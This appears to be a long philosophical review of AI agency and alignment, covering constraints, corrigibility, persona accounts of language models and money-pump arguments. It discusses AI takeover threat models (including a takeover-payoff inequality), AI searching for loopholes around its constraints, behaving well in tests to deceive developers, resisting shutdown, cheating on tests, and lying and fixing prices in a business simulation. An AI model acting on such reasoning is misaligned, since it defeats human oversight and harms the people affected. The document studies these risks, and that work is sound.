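In his main example, a man called Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to rescue anyone. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at a woman called Amber, and he knows that exactly one chamber contains a bullet. If the bullet is in the first chamber, firing would kill Amber, but not firing would result in many other deaths. If it is in any other chamber, firing would only frighten her and not firing would have no effect. If a killing has a weight of 1 and n is 0.1, firing has an expected weight of 0.01, which rounds to 0, so Ronnie compares outcomes. If there would be 1,000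 other deaths, not firing leads to 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths on average and firing leads to 0.01, so he fires.

But if Ronnie knew whether the bullet was in the first chamber, he wouldn't fire in either case, because he would either be certain to kill Amber or frighten her for nothing. Ronnie therefore violates Savage's sure-thing principle, a counterpart of the independence axiom. The principle requires that if you should choose an act whether or not some event happens, you should also choose it when you don't know whether the event happens. Barrington concludes that such agents don't maximise expected value.

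He denies that this makes them irrational. Coherence arguments show that an agent will get a worse outcome than it could have had, but an agent that judges some acts wrong regardless of their outcomes hasn't failed by its own standards. He also denies that training would gradually remove the constraints. Developers could penalise a medical AI for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. Or they could train one module to propose valuable acts and another to veto those that are too risky.

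The reply about irrationality is persuasive. The reply about training is weaker, because an agent may not learn exactly the rule its developers reward. A module that needs another's approval also has an incentive to find harmful acts that the other fails to recognise. Barrington acknowledges that an AI might look for loopholes in its duties. The rounding could create one, since a hundred separate 1% risks of a death, each rounded to zero, together carry a 63% chance of at least one death (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). He suggests making the rounding finer as the agent takes more risks.

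Absolute constraints could also help people keep control of an AI, because it could accept duties about its own shutdown that few people would accept about their own deaths. Barrington's agent might prefer that nobody press its shutdown button, but still recognise a duty not to interfere with the button and to comply when someone presses it.

### The argument from alien drives

Many people find the prospect of AI with non-human motives alarming. Carlsmith attributes the following argument to Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

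1. Current methods will produce AI systems with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such a system most wants will be a world that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, will be able to take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, it will take over and create a world that is worthless by human standards.

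Carlsmith calls motives human-like if human concepts structure them, even if no person has ever had them. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would count, as long as it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do.

Joe Carlsmith thinks the first step is plausible but uncertain. Language models learn human concepts from text, which makes it likelier that their motives will use those concepts. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. As of late 2025, Carlsmith had not seen a model reason that it was an alien with different values and should therefore take over. He also thinks that people who treat each bizarre failure as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier. But some models do seem strange. In a talk that December,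 by which time he had joined Anthropic, he showed a model's reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, in which the phrase "they parted illusions" kept recurring.

The second step comes from an older argument that human value is fragile. An AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might create a world of endless repetition. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a small error in an AI's long-term goals could be disastrous if the AI optimised for them hard enough. But the same would be true of a small error in human-like goals. Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely much on the older argument, because he expects current methods to produce errors much larger than one missing value.

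### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument concerns a kind of AI that developers shouldn't try to build. Yudkowsky distinguishes between two targets. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want after ideal reflection, so they could safely let it shape the future without correcting it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but somehow doesn't take over. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce a trustworthy sovereign, but he doesn't think developers should aim for one. Even an AI with perfect values would have reasons to take control from fallible humans, so a successful sovereign would still take over, though it would do good things afterwards.

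Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is a better target for now, but expect developers to miss it. They argue that if an AI has many drives, at least one is likely to be open-ended, so it could always get slightly more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that having some reason to take over doesn't mean that an AI will try. His reply can take the form of an inequality. The AI will attempt a takeover only if:

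p × G > (1 − p) × L + R

If an AI is certain that a takeover would succeed and has no aversion to the acts involved, any gain over its best permitted option is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. If the chance of success is 0.2, the gain must be more than four times what the AI would lose by failing, even if it has no such aversion. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that attempting takeover will have almost no downside for the AI. That may be true of a vastly superhuman system, but it is doubtful for a less capable one whose developers restrict what it can do.

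### Why strange motives might still be safe

Carlsmith wants corrigible AI to rely on motives against rogue actions, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. He argues that these motives don't have to be human-like to work. Suppose one AI values honesty and another values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If honesty stops the first AI from taking over, schmonesty may stop the second. It will fail only if it permits takeover where honesty wouldn't, in a situation where takeover is a real option. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some contrived statement would be a lie and both be trustworthy in practice.

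Carlsmith compares rejecting rogue actions to recognising cats in new photographs, and optimising the whole future to searching for the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers can recognise cats in most new photographs, but they make mistakes on specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool people, so their concept of a cat isn't quite ours. Finding the most cat-like image would require a closer match to the human concept, because a search through every possible image could turn up images on which the two concepts differ. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, and doesn't usually look for the most honest act available.

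He therefore asks for an argument that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that a small error in an AI's reasons for behaving safely would probably lead to catastrophe. He thinks nobody has given one. This is a serious gap in the case he attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares, because an AI could be strange in many ways without being dangerous in the situations it actually faces. But the lack of such an argument doesn't mean that corrigibility is robust. Image classifiers also differ importantly from AI agents, since they don't search for pictures that will fool them.

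### The nearest permitted route

Carlsmith concedes that an agent might search for ways around its own constraints. An AI that wants to make money over ten years but won't lie might mislead investors using only true statements. If it won't do that either, it might persuade someone else to mislead them. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Carlsmith notes that the classic argument for this problem would apply even to an AI that met the highest human standards of virtue, if it had enough routes to power. Making the AI's motives more human-like would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

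An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested that more capable AI might search much more. Suppose a constraint fails to block one in 10,000 harmful plans. An agent that considers five such plans will probably find them all blocked, but one that considers a million will find about a hundred that aren't, and can choose whichever serves its goal best. Carlsmith agreed that this problem arises for AI that optimises for long-term consequences. He thought its constraints would have to cover enough of the neighbouring plans, but wasn't sure that this would be very hard.

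The constraints must also have the right strength. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea, because an AI that gave infinite weight to not lying might become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it said counted as a lie. Barrington's rounding would reduce this obsession. Carlsmith would give each constraint a large but finite weight, and accepts that the AI will break the constraint when enough is at stake if the weight is too small, and may be too cautious to be useful if it is too large.

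A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that current training would make an AI care deeply about constraints. The commenter suggests that people follow norms largely because of how they see themselves, whereas training will direct most of an AI's effort towards results in the world. The constraints might then be superficial, and the AI might learn to get around them as it becomes smarter.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already made a related argument in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, on their book's website. They think that if developers tried to make an AI suspend its usual problem-solving when people want to correct it, such exceptions would be far more fragile than a unified set of dispositions. They add that even simple mathematical models of corrigibility have run into difficulties. Carlsmith answers that much of this research assumed an agent that maximises one consistent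 utility function over time. He expects corrigibility to fit agents that judge actions directly better. If he is right, the failed models are weaker evidence than they seem, but someone still has to show that the alternative works in a very capable agent.

Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, proposes a more unified design. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues for an AI that has no values of its own, defers entirely to its operators and is indifferent to shutdown. He expects any broader preferences, even good ones, to become distorted as the AI repeatedly improves itself. Such an AI would have no independent goal that constraints would have to restrain, and it would be very unlike a human agent.

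### Predicting an agent with strange motives

Carlsmith also concedes that alien motives are harder to predict. If we knew that an AI applied the concept of honesty as people do, we could predict its response to a new case by considering our own. With schmonesty, we would have to rely on how the AI had behaved before. Most of that evidence would come from situations in which it couldn't take over, but it would have to behave well the first time it could. An AI planning to take over might also behave well in tests to mislead its developers, which Carlsmith considers a serious danger.

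Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI's circumstances to differ greatly from those in training, since it would constantly have new options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to make the change smaller. They could increase an AI's capability only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know an emulation of a human brain before giving it an important job, when it would be a mistake to give it an intelligence-enhancing drug at the same moment as the job. Developers could also keep checking and training the AI on a random sample of its real work, so that it couldn't tell which tasks they were monitoring.

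These precautions are most plausible for AI only somewhat more capable than today's, because people have a better chance of judging its work and limiting its options. They would be much harder to maintain if capability rose suddenly. Carlsmith still considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power when those systems have strange drives. He hopes less capable AI can help researchers find a safer way to build superintelligence before anyone has to take that risk.

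## The view that AI agency will be, or must be, human-like

Carlsmith's concern about strange drives would matter less if AI agents turned out to resemble people. Some researchers expect this, or want it, for very different reasons:

- Developers train AI on human writing, so it acquires human concepts and characters.
- Nothing counts as an agent unless it has certain features of living or reasoning beings.
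- AI can't properly support what people do unless it deliberates as they do.

The view that AI agency will be, or must be, human-like can be a prediction, a claim about what agency is, or a recommendation. Experiments on trained models can test the prediction, but they can't settle what the word "agent" should mean. The recommendation is needed only if AI systems might otherwise not reason like humans.

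### Characters learned from human writing

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, develop the simulator account of language models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They call the characters that a model can produce personas, and argue that the model acquires them in pre-training, the first stage of training, when it learns only to predict text.

In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines the model's picture of who the Assistant is. Each example works as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply:

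P(character given reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply given character)

Suppose the model initially assigns a 98% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 2% probability that it is a saboteur. A careful programmer writes insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and a saboteur does so 50% of the time. After one example of unrequested insecure code, the probability of the saboteur rises from 2% to about 51%, since (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed near 2%.

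This would explain two surprising results that Marks and colleagues discuss. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, but they didn't become broadly malicious when the user in the training prompts asked for insecure code. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. However, Marks and colleagues think the formula is only an approximation, because training does more than update probabilities.

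Other researchers have looked for the characters inside models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3 7B, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They prompted each copy to write as an evil character and as a harmless one, and averaged the model's internal activity in each case. The difference between the averages is a persona vector:

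v = average activity when evil − average activity when harmless

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity makes its output more evil. The researchers could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training, and these early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. This is good evidence that post-training inherits some traits instead of creating them, but the inheritance is only partial. The earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means the same direction, and a vector for humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that researchers could detect emotions as accurately inside models with only pre-training as inside models with further training.

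Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a less obvious prediction. If post-trained models draw on characters from pre-training, a model that has had only pre-training should be able to recognise them. Amram secretly instructed a chat model to want to harm its users but to act helpfully because it had no opportunity. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, and Amram removed any answer that looked suspicious. A pre-trained model then computed how probable each remaining answer was after two descriptions of the assistant:

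score = log P(answer given "secretly wants to harm") − log P(answer given a neutral description)

A single answer revealed little, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. When the method compared a set of 30 from the secretly hostile assistant with a set from an ordinary one, it gave the hostile set the higher score 94% of the time. Amram also asked the chat model that had written the answers, and GPT-4.1, directly which assistant had written them. The chat model was right 36% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

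So the pre-trained model had information about the hidden character that chat models couldn't report. But this is a preprint by one independent researcher, who used small models and gave the assistants their intention through a prompt. A goal learned in training might not leave the same traces. The method also failed to distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship when the assistants wrote sequences of numbers instead of advice.

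Pre-training alone may not be enough to give a model a character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to give the assistant good values from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the resulting model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the difference between the two models appeared only after post-training.

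Developers also make their products seem human on purpose. Anthropic's shorter article, *The persona selection model*, grants that there is "some truth" in this explanation, because the company trains its model Claude to be conversational and warm. Claude's warmth is therefore weak evidence for the persona account. Better evidence comes from human-like behaviour that nobody had a reason to train. One Claude model, while running a vending machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and described the clothes it claimed to be wearing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse when it did.

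### What would count against the persona account

A character that comes from human writing doesn't have to be human. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but stories about dangerous AI often mention it. Developers may also want characters that are unlike people in some ways. An ideal assistant might be comfortable being switched off and able to coordinate with thousands of copies of itself, and few characters in fiction are like that. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest adding new stories about admirable AI to the training data. If developers do this well, the persona account itself predicts that AI will become less human-like in these respects.

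Models also make mistakes that people rarely make. Some have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, replied that it was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novelist who tries to portray a competent scientist but believes that water boils at 50°C, and so gives the scientist the same false belief. This is a reasonable explanation of each mistake, but if every strange act counts as a failed attempt to portray a human-like character, no behaviour could be evidence against the account.

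Stronger counter-evidence would be a goal that a model pursues whichever character it is playing, and that makes no sense for any of them. Marks and colleagues came close to testing for such a goal. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If the coin landed heads, the user would ask for a simple probability calculation, which Claude tends to prefer. If it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

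The Assistant hadn't yet spoken, so its preferences had affected text that wasn't its own. Perhaps the whole model has taken on those preferences, or perhaps the Assistant's traits carry over to the other characters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that post-trained models are no longer pure predictors of text.

A system could also deceive people without playing a dishonest character. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer, but the system still misleads its users. Studying Alice and Bob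 separately wouldn't reveal the deception.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI's agency comes from its characters. One view compares the model to an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask, and another compares it to a neutral simulation in which only the Assistant has goals. They lean towards explanations based on characters because a training process can more easily reuse an existing skill than build a new kind of agency. They also did not find these explanations any less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. But they accept that more post-training creates more opportunities for other kinds of agency, especially if AI has to control hundreds of factories or interpret data from sensors that people lack.

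The prediction is therefore plausible for agents that developers build from language models, but less so the more of an agent's ability comes from reinforcement learning. It isn't true of all agents, since AlphaZero learned to plan without training on any text. Human-like motives also wouldn't guarantee safety, just as Carlsmith argues they aren't necessary for it. In one simulation, people told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations, much as some human managers have done.

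### Agency as something that living things have

People who define agency by the features of living things don't need to dispute any of this evidence. They can accept that AI behaves like a person and deny that it acts. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the biological definition of agency to ChatGPT and similar systems. Their three conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

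| Condition | A bacterium | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself | Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | People build and maintain it |
| Normativity: its own existence determines what is good or bad for it | Sugar nourishes it and poisons damage it | Developers choose the measure of error that it learns to reduce |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | It swims towards sugar | It responds to a prompt, although each output then becomes part of its input |

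The last condition excludes events that merely benefit the system. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits but isn't acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. Adding memory, tools and planning brings a model closer to being the source of its actions, but it still has no needs of its own. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to keep pursuing his goal. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". Its text has the structure of purposeful action because people with purposes wrote the training data, but in their view the system doesn't care whether it succeeds.

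They acknowledge that their verdict depends on their theory of mind. They grant that language models could easily count as agents on a rival theory, which holds that having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires only that an agent interact with its surroundings, act without direct control and adapt. Fourie notes that this kind of approach deliberately separates agency from mental states.

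The biological conditions also don't require agents to resemble humans, because a bacterium meets them. They don't obviously exclude all machines either. A robot that had to find its own energy and rebuild its own parts, and that broke down if it didn't, might meet all three conditions and have nothing else in common with us. The definition is therefore a weak reason to expect human-like AI.

A system that fails all three conditions can still break into a computer or run a fraud, so failing them is also a poor reason to worry less about AI. Dennett's intentional stance may still be the best way to predict what such a system will do next. Barandiaran and Almendros criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistics, because doing so leaves the models' real abilities and risks unexamined.

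Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, calls the intelligence of living agents the archetype of general intelligence because it is the only example anyone has seen. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost any situation, including very unfamiliar ones. He argues that even a robot waiter would need autonomy, imagination, motivation of its own and lifelong learning, since without these it would constantly make bad choices or ask for instructions. He thinks it would also need drives, rooted in self-preservation.

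Minai thinks these abilities conflict with obedience and transparency, because an agent that can devise its own plans can also devise ways to deceive. He therefore proposes that developers can at most achieve bounded alignment, in which the agent's behaviour would almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects. This is roughly what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

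Minai makes a good case that a useful robot needs considerable independence, but his case for the drives is weaker. All the agents he learns from evolved, and animals that didn't try to survive left few descendants. Developers can select for other things. A robot waiter that has to recover after dropping a tray can do so without caring whether the restaurant replaces it. Omohundro's reason for avoiding shutdown wouldn't apply once another robot could serve the customers. Minai's definition also makes acting on one's own behalf part of intelligence, so by definition a system that handled every new situation equally well for someone else wouldn't be generally intelligent.

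Minai doesn't expect these agents to be like people. He says they may be "alien intelligences" whose thoughts and values humans can't understand, since they could copy their minds and wouldn't age as animals do. He therefore recommends designing them to be more like animals, so that people and AI can understand each other. He would also teach them values in stages as their abilities grow, as parents do with children. His archetype lists an agent's parts, such as perception, memory, drives and a model of the world, but whether the agent resembles a person depends on how developers build and combine them.

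### Whether agency brings norms with it

Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant have argued that agents share something more demanding than drives. Constitutivists think that action has standards of its own, as chess does. Someone who moves chess pieces without regard to the rules or to checkmate isn't playing chess, so anyone who does play is subject to the standards of the game. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that to act, rather than be pushed along by the strongest impulse, a person has to choose on a principle that unifies her as the author of the act. She thinks this ultimately commits the person to Kant's moral law. If the argument works and covers every agent, an AI that acts at all is subject to the same norms as humans.

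David Enoch objected to Korsgaard's view in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if she is right about what agency involves, we can imagine a being, which Enoch calls a shmagent, that behaves much as agents do but lacks the aim she considers essential to action. If a philosopher tells the shmagent that it isn't really an agent, it can agree and ask why it should want to be one. Enoch argues that the nature of agency can't be the source of the norms, because it gives the shmagent no reason to be an agent.

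Some constitutivists reply that nobody can ask the question from outside agency, because asking for a reason is already something that agents do. Enoch has answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to care about winning it. The philosophical dispute continues, but it has little effect on what we should expect from AI. An AI that empties a bank account does the same harm whether it is an agent or a shmagent. Constitutivists also have to allow that agents can act badly, since people do. Even a successful constitutivist argument would therefore show only which standards apply to an AI, not whether the AI will meet them.

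Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be superb at all three and want only to calculate more digits of π. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a system too simple to represent a complicated goal. The thesis is compatible with the view that morality binds every fully rational being, because a system might be an excellent planner without being fully rational.

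The thesis is a strong objection to the view that intelligence alone will make an AI good. But it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely, so it is compatible with the persona account. Someone could build a highly intelligent system whose only goal concerns π, even though systems that learn from human writing usually end up with more familiar goals.

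Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, reject Bostrom's use of the word "intelligence". In their view, a machine that finds efficient means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, however sophisticated it is. Bostrom could call the machine skilled instead, and it would be no less dangerous. But their recommendation doesn't depend on the definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed AI that tries to find out what people want and stays uncertain about it, so that it has a reason to ask for guidance and let people switch it off. Wright and Sparks reply that people sometimes want bad things, and that AI should also be able to judge which ends are worth pursuing. They suspect machines may never have the freedom Kant thought morality required.

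### Reasoning from within a practice

Wright and Sparks want AI to reason about goals as well as means. Peli Grietzer goes further in *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, and argues that rational people don't have final goals and rational AI shouldn't either.

Grietzer starts with the fact that a good life consists largely of rational activity, such as doing mathematics or being a friend, and asks what this activity is for. Friends have honest conversations partly to become closer, but also for their own sake, because the conversations are a large part of what is good about friendship.

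Grietzer argues that people align their actions to practices. A practice is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, in which doing well now tends to make it possible to do well later. His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of many other kinds. An elegant proof may suggest a new definition, which leads to a stronger theorem. A mathematician therefore promotes mathematics by doing it well. Grietzer's general formula is "promote x x-ingly", as in promoting kindness kindly and honesty honestly.

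This changes how people should reason about their values. Suppose we learn that freedom makes people healthier and richer. Grietzer takes this as evidence that freedom is a real value, because it supports other goods as a healthy organ supports the rest of the body. Someone who thinks in terms of final goals may instead conclude that freedom was only ever a means to health and wealth.

The formula works only if excellent actions lead to more excellence. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition, and he accepts that it can fail in unusual cases. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would do more for mathematics than a brilliant proof. He thinks that in ordinary life, the best way to advance mathematics by doing mathematics is to do it well.

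Grietzer's argument about AI rests on what he calls a type mismatch. Scientists can work together because they mostly promote their theories by publishing research. If each of them tried to maximise the amount of truth in the world by any available means, some would use propaganda, bribery and fraud to promote theories they believed. An AI that treated science as a quantity to maximise might do the same. It would also face questions that have no sensible answer, such as whether to fill the universe with copies of classical Greek philosophy because Aristotle was so good at it. A philosopher never has to ask this, because she is only trying to contribute to the philosophy around her. Grietzer concludes that an AI meant to support human activities must deliberate in the same form as the people engaged in them.

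He gives a rough decision rule for an agent that values some quality x:

score of an act = f(how x the act is) + g(how x the agent's later acts will be)

Both functions have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. For example, let x be honesty, with f at most 10 and g at most 3. An AI assistant has three options:

| Option | Honesty now (f) | Later honesty (g) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 9 | 1 | 10 |
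| Answer less fully, and use the time to fix a fault that makes its later answers misleading | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Lie to its developers to get an upgrade that would make it far more honest for years | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An honest agent gives up a little honesty now for a large improvement later, but it won't lie, no matter how much honesty the lie would produce. Grietzer thinks the same reasoning applies to corrigibility. An AI that maximised its own future corrigibility would have a reason to seize control from anyone who might later make it less corrigible, which is the opposite of what its developers wanted.

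Grietzer acknowledges that one could still describe an agent with this rule as maximising expected utility, but the utility function would have to refer to the agent's own acts in complicated ways. The essay therefore challenges the assumption that a rational agent values outcomes separately from how it brings them about, more than it challenges the axioms.

Grietzer also claims that agents of this kind are stable. Training strengthens whatever succeeds, so an AI that succeeds by honest means becomes more disposed to honesty. He contrasts this with a government that uses a secret police to try to protect democracy and pays it more whenever it reports an enemy, so the police gradually become a threat to democracy. The claim depends on honest methods working about as well as dishonest ones. Training often doesn't meet this condition, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on tests. Grietzer describes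 what suitable training would have to achieve but reports no experiment that achieved it.

Grietzer is also unsure where a practice ends. An AI that is doing mathematics may open a programming tool or search for recent papers. Turning the Earth into computers would also help it do mathematics, so his account needs some way to exclude that. AI that supports other people's practices raises a related problem. An AI marriage counsellor on Mars might treat its clients with perfect tact but still take the Earth's resources to become a better counsellor. Grietzer's solution is to add virtues that apply to every activity, so that the counsellor does everything kindly, honestly and peacefully. The safety of such an AI would then depend mostly on these virtues, which developers would have to instil reliably.

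Grietzer's argument also fails to show that every AI must share our form of reasoning. A program that checks proofs supports mathematicians without caring about mathematics. An agent with more discretion could avoid doing harm in another way, such as by following Barrington's absolute constraints. And some rational people do seem to have final goals. The doctors and nurses who eradicated smallpox wanted the disease gone, and they had no reason to regret that their success ended the campaign. Grietzer does establish that much human activity doesn't fit the model of an agent that pursues a goal by any means, and that an AI built on that model could damage what it was meant to help. This is a good reason to develop AI that reasons from within practices, especially for work with wide discretion.

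Grietzer thinks this kind of agency is natural for both biological and artificial agents. But an AI that reasoned this way would not necessarily resemble a person in other respects. It could share the form of human deliberation while devoting itself to a practice that no person would find interesting.

### What people and AI agents share

Chai and Railton describe a more modest similarity between human and AI agency. Capacities for representation, planning, learning and so on make up what they call a functional kind, because they work together to let a system pursue a goal as circumstances change. A sponge larva drifting towards a reef may follow the same path as a grain of sand in the current, but only the larva adjusts to what it meets.

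The connection between acting and learning is central to Chai and Railton's account. An agent acts because it expects some result, so every action also tests that expectation. If the result is different, the agent can revise its picture of the world. Chai and Railton think agency and intelligence developed together in animals for this reason, and they expect AI research to give agency a larger role. People and AI agents can share this cycle of expectation, action and correction even if they share no emotions or values.

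Human agency involves much more than the basic capacities. Chai and Railton mention memory of particular events, self-reflection, understanding of other minds, feelings, and regulating one's conduct by norms. They also note that people can revise their final goals as well as their plans, whereas a driverless car chooses only the route to a destination set by its passenger. They suggest that this flexibility helps living agents cope with changing circumstances and discover new things. They don't think the difference is permanent, because nothing in the general idea of agency requires goals to come from outside. Developers who want more adaptable AI may therefore have a reason to let it revise its goals, which would make it more like us but also harder to control.

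## Whether avoiding exploitation requires a utility function, and what a utility function predicts

Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may prefer neither, even if the salary in law rises slightly. This person violates completeness, the axiom of expected utility theory that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue that agents that violate the axioms will waste things they value. If an AI agent can leave some options unranked without wasting anything, their argument doesn't show that capable agents become expected utility maximisers.

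People also disagree about what we would learn if the argument succeeded. A utility function can assign value to anything, including the exact movements an agent happens to make. So even if we know that an agent maximises one, we may not be able to tell whether it pursues goals or seeks power.

### The money pump for completeness

A person can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer whichever pile gets an extra dollar. The person considering two careers has what philosophers call a preferential gap, meaning they have no preference and a small improvement to either career wouldn't give them one.

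Suppose an AI agent books holidays for a family. A is a cottage by the sea for $500, A− is the same cottage for $550, and B is a flat in the city. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has no preference between B and either of the others (a preferential gap). No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A−. A and A− would then have the same number, even though the agent prefers A.

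The agent has booked A, and knows that it will receive two offers:

1. It can swap A for B. It doesn't prefer A, so it may accept.
2. If it accepts, it can swap B for A−. It doesn't prefer B, so it may accept again.

An agent that makes both swaps has the same cottage and $50 less. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of money pump in 1997. This pump is weaker than the one for circular preferences, in which the agent prefers each new item to the one it gives up. Here the agent could refuse either swap without acting against its preferences.

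In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule always blocks the loss. Once the agent has given up the $500 cottage, the rule excludes the $550 one, so the agent keeps the flat. The flat is no worse than what the agent started with, and the agent's preferences still have gaps.

Thornley argues that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences if it knows which offers are coming and plans backwards from the last one. Suppose it gives up A for a later choice between B and C. It would have to act against a preference only if the rule excluded B for being worse than A, and C was worse than B. But then both would be worse than A, so the agent would have kept A. An agent that doesn't know what is coming can still lose money, but the loss may come from its ignorance rather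 than its preferences.

The arguments for the other axioms also depend on completeness. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published the most extensive set of money-pump arguments in 2022, and his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley adds that no theorem shows that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, though defenders of expected utility often claim this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

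Shah replied that a theorem about money pumps is easy to prove. If an agent names a price for every swap, and no cycle of swaps makes it lose money overall, then its preferences can't be circular. But he acknowledged that this assumes completeness, since an agent that can price every swap has no gaps in its preferences. Other critics thought Thornley was quibbling over the word "theorem". The more important question is whether agents with gaps can avoid exploitation, and Thornley's rule gives them a way to do so.

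### Whether earlier options still matter

Gustafsson rejects the rule. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the agent. When the booking agent has the flat and can swap it for the $550 cottage, the $500 cottage is no longer available. The agent doesn't prefer the flat to the $550 cottage, so it has no reason to refuse the swap.

Gustafsson uses this principle to construct a stronger pump. If the second swap is rational but the two swaps together are not, the first swap must have been the mistake. A rational agent would therefore have to keep A whenever giving it up leads to a choice between B and A−. Gustafsson then sets up a series of choices in which an agent with gaps in its preferences must take a loss if it follows both this requirement and those preferences. He also observes that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify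 Thornley's rule, since an agent with complete preferences could avoid them equally well.

Thornley is willing to grant that the agent has no reason to refuse the more expensive cottage, but he says Gustafsson is asking what reason requires, while the debate about AI is over what advanced systems will do. A system might follow the rule even if no philosopher could justify it. Thornley adds that most people don't judge actions only by their consequences, and that AI could be better than people at remembering what it has turned down. Gustafsson answers that many people may be irrational, and that his objection had nothing to do with poor memory.

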